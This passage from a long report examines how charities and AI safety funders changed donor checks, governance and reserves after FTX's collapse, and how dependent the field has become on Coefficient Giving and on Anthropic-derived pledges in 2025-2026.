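Chen could have given Ellison a second chance without giving her this job, and Robinson hoped she would find other good uses for her skills. The pseudonym is harder to defend than the hire. It did far less harm than FTX's secrecy, but Manifund's donors and users dealt with "Carol" for two months without knowing who she was, which many of them would have considered important. Chen's offer to let people inspect Manifund's code, finances and Ellison's own contributions was a sensible safeguard, but it would have been more useful in July.

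On 12 September Chen wrote on X that this "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not. He also wrote that the people behind Manifund had been "just me" before Ellison joined. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) called the fallout catastrophic, based on Chen's remarks and the Centre's withdrawal. It is unclear how many donors left. Manifund seems to have survived the autumn. On 23 November Jacobin illustrated its article about effective altruism's finances with a photograph of Ellison leaving court and a caption about her new job.

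## What charities changed in donor checks and governance

Before accepting a large gift, a charity is supposed to find out who the donor is and where the money comes from, a process usually called donor due diligence. In early 2022, Bankman-Fried would have passed many of the standard checks. Others would have given a charity good reasons to be careful with his money, but probably wouldn't have uncovered the theft of customers' deposits.

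### What a charity should check

Charity trustees in England and Wales have a legal duty to protect their charity's money and reputation, and their regulator, the Charity Commission, counts donor checks as part of that duty. Its *Chapter 2* (2011) lists five steps: identify the donor, verify the identity if the risks are high, understand the donor's business, understand what the donor wants from the charity, and watch for anything unusual. Trustees should do more when the gift is larger or the donor riskier, but they don't have to research everyone who puts coins in a collection box. The Fundraising Regulator, which sets the code for British charity fundraising, takes the same view and expects charities to finish the checks before they accept the money. Many AI safety groups are American and outside these rules, but the same checks would be useful to them.

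If the donor is a company, trustees can look it up in the official register and read what others have written about it. They should find out whether any allegations were proven and how old they are. The Charity Commission's *Tool 6*, a questionnaire for trustees, also covers whether the police or a regulator investigated and what the outcome was.

The Commission's warning signs include unusually large one-off gifts, money from a known donor that arrives through an unknown company, and money from countries with looser financial regulation than Britain's. Trustees who suspect that a gift came from crime should keep it apart from the charity's other money and report it to the police. They should not return the money or contact the donor.

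A charity should look more closely at a donor who offers tens of millions of dollars. It should ask how the donor got rich and how much of the wealth is cash, read the audited accounts of the donor's companies, and check whether anyone deciding on the gift also works for the donor.

A charity also needs a written policy for refusing gifts, because it is hard to think clearly about turning down $5 million after someone has offered it. The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) tells trustees to start from the position that they will accept a donation, and in difficult cases to weigh the risks of refusing it against those of keeping it. They can consider ethics where it is likely to affect the charity's interests. They should record the gifts they refuse and the risky ones they accept, so that they can show how they decided. The Chartered Institute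 of Fundraising's *Creating a Donations Acceptance and Refusal Policy* adds that a charity's governing document may forbid returning gifts, so trustees should read it before writing the policy.

### How FTX would have done in early 2022

| Check | What a charity could have found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A famous founder, but several companies that might be paying | Pass, with a question about the payer |
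| Source of wealth | A fast-growing exchange that investors valued at $32 billion | Pass |
| Legal record | No criminal charges against Bankman-Fried | Pass |
| Audited accounts | An audit report on FTX by a little-known firm, apparently nothing on Alameda | Flag |
| Board | No working board | Flag |
| Related companies | One man controlled both the exchange and a firm trading on it | Flag |
| Location | A parent company in Antigua and headquarters in the Bahamas | Weak flag |
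| Conflicts of interest | Two Effective Ventures trustees also worked for or advised the donor's foundation | Flag |
| References | Former colleagues with serious complaints from 2018 | Flag |

The lack of board oversight would have been the easiest problem for a charity to find at FTX. John J. Ray III, who took over the company on the day it filed for bankruptcy, told the court a week later that many of its companies had apparently never held a board meeting (*Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, 2022). His team later investigated and described board oversight as "effectively non-existent" and found no internal audit function, according to Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange’s New Management*. A charity could have asked who the directors were and when they had last met. Bankman-Fried could have lied, but only by inventing names and dates that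 someone might check.

The accounts are a harder case because FTX did have auditors. Armanino, a firm Ray knew, audited the American exchange. The international exchange used Prager Metis, which Ray did not know. Prager Metis advertised itself as the first accounting firm with a headquarters in the metaverse, a virtual world. It issued its two reports on FTX in July 2021 and April 2022, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026). A charity could therefore have seen only the first report when the Future Fund opened in February 2022.

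Prager Metis's audit report on FTX would have wrongly reassured most readers. The SEC (2024) alleged that the firm had not properly assessed whether it was competent to audit FTX and had failed to understand the extra risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm paid a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2026 the partner who led the audits accepted a two-year suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026).

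No one could have expected a charity worker with no accounting training to spot what the auditors missed. But anyone could have asked for Alameda's audited accounts, and Ray's team could find none. Critics have also cited the lack of an audit opinion on FTX's internal controls, but that was a weaker warning sign because auditors of private companies don't normally give one.

Charities might have learned the most by asking where Bankman-Fried got the cash to give away, since his fortune was mostly unsold shares. Alameda's balance sheet for September 2022 listed loans of $1 billion to him and $543 million to Nishad Singh, though Ray warned that he had no confidence in it. If a charity had asked in February and heard that Alameda was lending its owner the money, it could then have asked where Alameda got it.

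The payments also matched one of the Commission's warning signs, since some grants came from Alameda or North Dimension. A finance officer could have noticed that the name on the bank transfer differed from the name on the grant.

None of this proved fraud, since young companies often have weak boards and many crypto exchanges are based offshore. A charity that refused every such donor would have turned away a lot of legitimate money. A more sensible response would have been to accept smaller instalments, avoid hiring on the strength of future grants, keep some money in reserve, and not vouch for the donor in public. Each step would have reduced the damage in November, whatever the reason FTX failed.

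### What the investors' mistake proves

Professional investors also missed the fraud, and Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) noted that some of them were among the most sophisticated in the world. If these investors couldn't find the missing deposits, a small non-profit had little chance of finding them.

The investors' checks on FTX were less reassuring than the number of investors suggests. Ray counted about 600 outside investors in the international exchange, including endowments and sovereign wealth funds, who together owned about a quarter of it. They held roughly 0.04% each on average, and nobody except the founders held more than 2%. An investor with a small stake has little power to demand a proper board and little reason to pay for a long investigation, particularly when hundreds of others seem satisfied.

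FTX's investors also relied on some of the same evidence. The SEC alleged that FTX provided the Prager Metis audit reports in connection with a sale of shares, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Enters Proposed Consent Judgments with Prager Metis to Resolve Separate Actions* (2024). Six hundred investors who read the same bad audit provide much less assurance than 600 independent checks would.

Charities also had less to gain than investors from accepting the risk. An investor who notices that a company has no working board may buy the shares anyway, because a stake that grows tenfold pays for several that fail. The most a charity can gain is its grant.

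Charities had less access to FTX's finances than investors did, but some people in effective altruism knew much more about Bankman-Fried himself, because they had worked with him or heard from people who had left Alameda. One forum member later argued that influential people had known about his penthouse and that FTX had paid far above the market price to sponsor an e-sports team, and that both should have led to more scrutiny. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, replied that the penthouse had struck him as odd but seemed only a minor warning sign compared with how chaotic start-ups can be.

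The comparison with investors is a good defence against the charge that charities should have discovered the theft, but a weak one against the charge that they should have noticed how badly FTX was run, because many investors may have noticed this and bought shares anyway.

### Who should do the checking

English law makes each charity's trustees responsible for checking donors. They can get help with the checks but can't delegate the responsibility. This works for a university with a compliance office, but it would have been absurd to expect the same of students with $5,000 summer grants. It would also have been wasteful for every recipient of the Future Fund's 262 grants and investments to investigate the same donor separately.

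When charities check donors separately, they also don't learn what others have found. If MITRE or Our World in Data found something worrying before turning down the fund's money, the grantees had no way to benefit from it.

The fund's own staff were better placed to check the donor than the charities were. They could have asked for directors' names, accounts and loan agreements before making any grants, and Bankman-Fried would have found it awkward to refuse the people he had hired to give his money away. But he was also their employer, and staff who concluded that he was an unsafe donor would have been arguing for closing their own fund.

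The remaining option was a shared body, which the movement didn't have. Gooen raised the problem in 2023 while working on a reform project with Julia Wise, of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, and Sam Donald, of Open Philanthropy. In a comment on Wise's summary of the project, he wrote that no organisation had been responsible for examining effective altruism's relationship with FTX. He added that funders are often the most powerful people in the field and don't like being investigated.

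A shared investigator would also depend on its funder, which was most likely to be Open Philanthropy, the donor whose failure would do the most harm. Many small contributions from grantees would be safer but harder to collect. The cost is modest. One forum member suggested $60,000 for a serious look at FTX, which was less than 0.05% of what the Future Fund had granted by June 2022.

A shared check could also mislead every charity at once. If an investigator had cleared FTX in March 2022, charities would probably have trusted FTX more, just as investors trusted the audits. It would be safer for the investigator to publish facts, such as who sits on the board and which accounts exist, and let each charity decide how much risk to take. A charity with other donors could reasonably accept money that would be too dangerous for a charity with none.

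### What Effective Ventures changed

The best evidence of reform comes from Effective Ventures. It had a donor policy before FTX failed, but Robinson wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that he didn't know how much work had gone into applying it. After the collapse, the charities began checking the background of everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. The Centre had previously hired a firm to research donors at a lower threshold, $20,000 a year, so the improvement depends on staff doing the checks.

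Effective Ventures staff look donors up in World-Check One, a commercial database that draws mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. Staff also keep a private list of people whose money they won't take, and they give more weight than before to doubts about someone's character, even without evidence of a crime. By October 2024, at least one project had decided not to approach a donor as a result, but the new checks had not led Effective Ventures to return any donations.

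Robinson thought these checks were unlikely to have uncovered the fraud at FTX, since a database of known offenders doesn't include people who haven't been caught. He thought uncovering it would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. Even an audit may not have been enough, since FTX had passed two by the spring of 2022. The attention to character is probably the more important change, because the people who left Alameda in 2018 had a lot to say about Bankman-Fried's character.

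Other reforms dealt with weaknesses that FTX's collapse had exposed. In mid-2022 Effective Ventures had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered only the projects in Britain, while the projects' combined budgets exceeded $100 million. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made the decisions. Both then appointed chief executives and hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff.

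Financial controls failed in 2022 when some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, and so drew on Effective Ventures' general funds. The charities introduced rules on what projects can spend and how much they must keep in reserve. Robinson also advised non-profits to ask donors for money in advance. This protects a charity if a donor fails before paying, but if the donor is insolvent, it also increases the amount that the bankruptcy estate can claim back.

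New board members now fill in forms about their investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships. The boards ask about conflicts before every vote and send annual reminders. Staff have to report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management. According to Robinson, board members now step aside so often that the boards may be losing useful advice. This is a much smaller problem than the confusion over trustees' roles in 2022.

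The charities made their whistleblowing policy easier to find, offered several people to contact, some less involved in effective altruism than others, and set up anonymous forms that go to the boards. They don't promise complete confidentiality, because an investigation may require revealing who complained. An employee who suspects a chief executive can now report it without going through them. But the system covers Effective Ventures' staff, not its donors' staff, so it wouldn't have covered someone at Alameda in 2018.

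Most of these details come from Robinson, who led many of the changes. The Charity Commission separately confirmed that the British charity had strengthened its finance and legal teams and improved its policies. Robinson says the charity made these changes without waiting for the regulator to recommend them. He admits they would have been cheaper before the crisis, when lawyers did not have to work at short notice. The Mintz investigation and related legal work alone cost more than $750,000.

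Robinson concluded more broadly that effective altruist organisations undervalue experience, especially in law and finance, compared with intelligence and shared values. One commenter, who had wanted to make the same case, listed every major problem at Effective Ventures to see whether outside experts had helped. The results were mixed, both for this commenter and for a second person who tried the exercise. Another commenter pointed out that experts will struggle to repair a bad system if they arrive after insiders have built it. The lists are therefore weak evidence of whether an experienced finance director in 2020 would have prevented the trouble.

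The projects that have since left Effective Ventures could keep its policies or write their own, and it is unclear how many kept the donor checks. The checks are simpler now that the projects are independent, because each one decides only for itself whose money to accept. But more organisations now need someone to do them.

### Reforms in the wider movement

The 2023 reform project took about two months of one person's time in total. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read through a year of forum posts on reform. The three first called the project a taskforce, but later regretted the name because it sounded more official than the project was.

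Wise, Gooen and Donald found few clear improvements, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given reform would help or do harm. Their *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists what they produced: advice for boards, conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, a guide to whistleblowing, and lessons from people who had worked under bad leaders. Organisations could use or ignore these resources, and nobody seems to have recorded how many adopted them.

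The project also recommended work too large for three people, including more capacity to investigate suspicious organisations, shared risk management and a full inquiry into the movement's links with FTX. Gooen still wanted to see such work, but he said it might not be urgent because a similar disaster was unlikely soon and many of the movement's leaders were busy with AI. A commenter objected that something important but never urgent can be put off until it is too late.

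Effective altruism has made the least progress on reforming how it treats donors in public. Nobody appears to have formally limited how donors are celebrated, although praise was one of the things Bankman-Fried got from the movement. A workable rule would let a charity thank donors and describe what their money funded, but not present a current donor as a moral example. The charity would lose some goodwill from donors who like attention, but it would have less praise to retract if one of them went to prison.

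### How much to keep in reserve

Checks can't catch every bad donor, and honest donors fail too. Reserves help in both cases. Suppose an AI safety group spends $2 million a year and gets half of it from one donor. If the donor goes bankrupt and the group has to return half of a $1 million gift that the group spent the year before, the group loses $1 million of income and owes $500,000. The failure costs it $1.5 million, or nine months of spending.

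If the chance of this is 5% a year, the group will typically lose $1.5 million in one year out of 20 and nothing in the other 19. The expected loss is $75,000 a year, which is less than 4% of the budget, and a director going only by that figure might reasonably decide that the risk isn't worth much attention.

The next table shows how much the group could spend in the year after the failure, assuming its other donors still give $1 million and it pays the $500,000 at once.

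| Reserve | Available to spend | Share of normal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | 25% |
| $75,000 | $575,000 | 29% |
| $500,000 (three months) | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 million (six months) | $1.5 million | 75% |
| $1.5 million (nine months) | $2 million | 100% |

A reserve equal to the expected loss barely helps, because the group would still have to dismiss most of its staff and couldn't easily rehire them when new money arrived. Saving $75,000 every year doesn't solve the problem either. Reaching $1.5 million would take 20 years, and if the donor has a 5% chance of failing each year, there is a 64% chance that it fails within that time.

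Lower odds of a default also don't reduce the money the group needs to withstand one. At the 1.3% chance that Metaculus users gave for an FTX default in 2022, the expected loss falls to $19,500, but the group still needs $1.5 million to get through the year unharmed.

Groups could share the cost of a reserve if their donors were unrelated. Take ten groups like this one, each with a different main donor and a 5% risk of losing that donor in a given year. A common fund of $3 million would cover two such losses in the same year, and three or more would happen in only about 1% of years. If all ten groups depended on the same donor, the fund would need $15 million, because they would all need help at once. AI safety in 2022 was much closer to this single-donor case. Other donors may also have less to give that year, as happened when technology shares and crypto prices fell together.

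Reserves are expensive. To save $1.5 million in three years, the group would have to set aside $500,000 a year, a quarter of its budget. With a staff of 12, that could mean doing without three researchers for those three years. The full reserve might earn $60,000 a year at 4% interest, which is not enough to pay one researcher. Donors may also prefer groups that appear to need the money.

A reserve can also lead an estate to demand more, since estates tend to settle for less with charities that have little money, as the FTX estate did with Lightcone. If the group in the example had $1.5 million in the bank, the estate might insist on recovering the whole $1 million gift. The failure would then cost the group $2 million, more than its reserve could cover.

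For most groups, keeping three to six months of spending in reserve is probably a reasonable compromise. It would not prevent cuts, but it would give the director time to look for other donors before dismissing anyone. A group that gets most of its money from one young company should keep more, or at least hold back part of each grant until the two-year period for clawbacks has passed. A group that thinks the next two years will decide how AI turns out has a reason to keep less, provided its staff know how little protection they would have if the donor ran into trouble.

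## Dependence on a few donors since 2022

Losing the Future Fund at first made AI safety more dependent on its largest funder. Open Philanthropy provided roughly 65% of the money from the main philanthropic funders in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 58% in 2023.

This happened partly because the Future Fund had provided 29% of the money in 2022, so its closure raised every other donor's share. If nothing else had changed, Open Philanthropy's share would have risen from 44% to 62%. Its share for 2024 depends on the source. Open Philanthropy gave more that year, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for all causes also rose, from $33 million to $41 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If all of that went to AI safety, Open Philanthropy provided about 59% of the money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists only $13.2 million from the fund, which would put Open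 Philanthropy's share at 79%, but the $13.2 million is probably too low, since most of the fund's grants go to AI.

One reliable donor may still be safer than two donors if one of the two is a fraud, but even a reliable donor can change its mind. By early 2025 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including LessWrong and other organisations in its community. A grantee dropped in this way loses future funding, much as it would if the donor went bankrupt, but does not face clawback of past grants.

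### The donor mix in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. It lists 13 funders, with estimates of what each gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table groups these funders and adds each group's share. Tallinn and Moskovitz both give through shared funds, so the table shows their money separately from that of the funds' other donors.

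| Source | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| Moskovitz, through other funds | None listed | 0% | $34M | 2% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $35M | 6% | $44M | 2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation | $30M, with no figure for Astralis | 5% | $200M | 11% |
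| Smaller funds | $32M | 6% | $124M | 7% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, therefore expects to provide a bit more than half of the money in 2026. Its share could be lower, because its $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. If a fifth of that went to biosecurity and other causes, its share of AI safety funding would be 48%. Its share could also be higher, because some of the newer donors may give less than the table suggests. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. If the foundation gave only $130 million and Longview gave $100 million, Coefficient's share would be 61%. Some money also appears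 twice in the table, because Coefficient supports other funders listed there.

Tallinn's share has shrunk the most, from about a fifth of the field's money in 2022 to about 2% now, even though he has roughly doubled his giving. The 2025 figure slightly overstates his AI giving, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund grants at 86%. Moskovitz became the fund's second donor in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the main round's $63 million. A group with grants from both Coefficient and the fund may therefore now depend on him for both.

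The table omits governments and companies because nobody seems to have added up their grants to outside researchers. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million from charities and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year. That is more than Tallinn gives, but it can't be used for salaries.

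If Coefficient stopped giving, the other donors in the table would still expect to give about $850 million a year, 50% more than the whole field received in 2025. The field is clearly safer in that respect than it was. But many grantees could not simply apply elsewhere, because the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, and Macroscopic and Astralis mostly find their own grantees. The largest grants would be especially hard to replace. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution. Among the other funders in the table, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give that much in total this year.

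Individual organisations' funding can also be much less diversified than the field's. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists about $26.1 million from Coefficient in 2026 and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a ratio of 40 to 1. Funding for FAR.AI, a safety research group, appears more diversified. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and an industry fund. But the list does not show how much each gave, and having five donors offers little protection if one provides most of the money.

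### The promises from Anthropic

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could bring in far more money than everything in the table, but it could also make the field depend on a single company again. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its staff and its seven founders have promised. The values below use the closing share price on 23 November, $87.64.

| Source | Value | What could delay or stop the money |
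|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff, and the company's match | About $70 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

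Anthropic adds three shares to every share that longer-serving employees pledge, so one who pledges $1 million can direct $4 million to charity. About half the staff take part. Much of this money may go first into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on.

If AI safety groups received just 1% of the total, they would have $2.6 billion, more than the field's whole expected funding for 2026. It is far from certain that they will receive this much. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example of such a group is workers affected by AI. Safety groups may therefore have to seek money from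 Anthropic's staff and founders, whose priorities are mostly unknown. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

Anthropic's gifts so far are tiny compared with the pledges, and few are for AI safety. The company has promised $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local groups. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits. The funding closest to safety work is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic also contributes to the Alignment Project, but the amount is not public.

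### Is this FTX again?

Months before Anthropic's flotation, some effective altruists drew a comparison with 2022, when people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, the new money vanished within months, and more people were left competing for the old amount. An Anthropic employee also warned before the flotation against treating it as certain. It did happen, but a group that hires in December 2026 because of it is still counting on money that most of the donors can't yet give.

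A repeat of the fraud looks very unlikely. Anthropic sells AI services and, unlike FTX, has no pool of customers' deposits to take. American law also requires a company going public to publish audited annual accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that investors could also see what the company's charitable giving would cost them. Fraud is still possible. FTX had auditors too, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy.

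Even an honest company can lose most of its value. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing quickly. The Associated Press's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of an AI bubble. Canelakes calculates that the value of pledges from the company and its staff fell by $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday, as the share price dropped from about $95 to $87.64. The drop in the pledges' value is more than six times what the whole field expects to receive this year.

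The Public Benefit Fund magnifies these swings. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The first such rise could therefore slightly more than double the fund's value. A charity that budgeted for that increase would be more exposed to changes in Anthropic's value than an ordinary shareholder is.

The number of donors is an improvement on 2022. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if half of them give, one donor's arrest or change of mind could not stop the money. They all own shares in the same company, so a fall in the share price would affect them all, but this risk ends for each donor who sells and gives away the cash. Their gifts should also be safer from clawback than FTX's were, since the money would not come from a failing company. The founders' pledge is more like the situation in 2022, because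 the seven founders work together and could reconsider it at the same time.

The founders will also keep control of the company even if they honor their giving pledge. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) explains that a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a working board. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint most of the directors. Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

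Other donors would lose money in the same crash. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new donor in the 2026 figures, owes its wealth to its stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and, according to their spokesperson, moved the stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If that non-profit funds AI safety, part of the money from these longtime donors also depends on Anthropic's share price.

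Donations from Anthropic's staff create a conflict of interest that FTX's money did not. The Future Fund's AI grantees had no professional reason to assess a crypto exchange, but many AI safety groups test Anthropic's models, criticise its safety plans and argue for laws that would bind it. This conflict can matter even if nobody at Anthropic threatens a grantee, because a director who hopes for donations from its staff can guess which findings would be unwelcome. Critics also expect these donors to favour technical research that fits the company's view of safety over campaigns to stop companies from building more powerful systems. That seems likely even if every donor is sincere, because most people who support such campaigns would not work at Anthropic.

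Two funders have taken steps to protect their independence. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that their policy grants can't affect their own wealth. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It has well over a dozen donors, none dominant, and hoped to raise about $100 million in 2026. That is about 5% of the field's expected funding, but it could pay for a good deal of work that Anthropic's staff might not want to support.

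People outside AI safety have reason to be more enthusiastic. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild-animal charity, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, though Epoch's list suggests that some have found this hard to do.

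### Fast and delegated grants after the Future Fund

The Future Fund's practice of letting outsiders recommend grants continued after the fund collapsed. Austin Chen started Manifund in 2023. In his announcement with Carol, he described much of Manifund's current work as "directly inspired" by the Future Fund's approach. Several other programmes now also make quick decisions or give individuals their own budgets.

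| Programme | Who decides | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Regrantors and individual donors | $7.05M to about 167 projects in 2026, by 1 November | Sometimes days |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants | About 40 people with $400,000 to $500,000 each | About $20M in budgets | Faster than its main rounds |
| BlueDot Impact | Staff | $9.15M in 1,276 grants, almost all in 2026 | 5 days on average for small grants |
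| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About one full-time employee | More than 150 grants since 2023, and about $40M expected in 2026 | Built for urgent gaps |
| grantmaking.ai | Reviewers | $1M to 33 projects in 2026 | One round so far |

Manifund has funded almost exactly as many projects this year as the Future Fund's regrantors did by June 2022, but its average is about $42,000 per project, compared with their $185,000. Its main safeguard is that its proposals, grants and finances are public, whereas the Future Fund kept its list of regrantors secret. Manifund is still not very independent. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million through it by 1 November, which would be almost 40% of its total for the year. That fund is hard to examine, because Manifund's grants database itemises only 9% of what the fund appears to have given.

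BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, comes closest to replacing the small grants that students and career changers got from the Future Fund. Its average grant is about $7,200, and applying for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and in September 2026 handed it its own career-change programme. Applicants get a faster answer than before, but much of the money still comes from the field's largest donor.

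Lightcone Commons, the programme Habryka set up in 2026, has a check on individual judgement. Its "direct grantors" can fund a project immediately and get the money back from whatever the evaluators allocate to it in the next round. If the evaluators allocate nothing, the grantors get nothing back. The Future Fund rewarded regrantors when its staff later backed their choices, but this rule also makes a poor choice costly.

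Mistakes in fast grantmaking are hard to undo. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it found objectionable, but he had already received a speculation grant. The fund's chief executive said its slower main round had also caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The fund has since asked nine outside organisations for advice on disputed grants, without giving them a veto.

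Coefficient has also revived the Future Fund's ambition to find founders for very large projects. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million as they grow.

Evaluation is still the weakest part of these programmes. grantmaking.ai published a retrospective within weeks of finishing its first round. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and the round funded 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. That is useful evidence of unmet demand, but the retrospective came too early to show what the funded projects achieved. No programme appears to have followed up with both its successful and rejected applicants a few years later, as Parker Whitfill had suggested to the Future Fund. Manifund could try this now, since its oldest grants date from 2023 and its unfunded proposals are also public.
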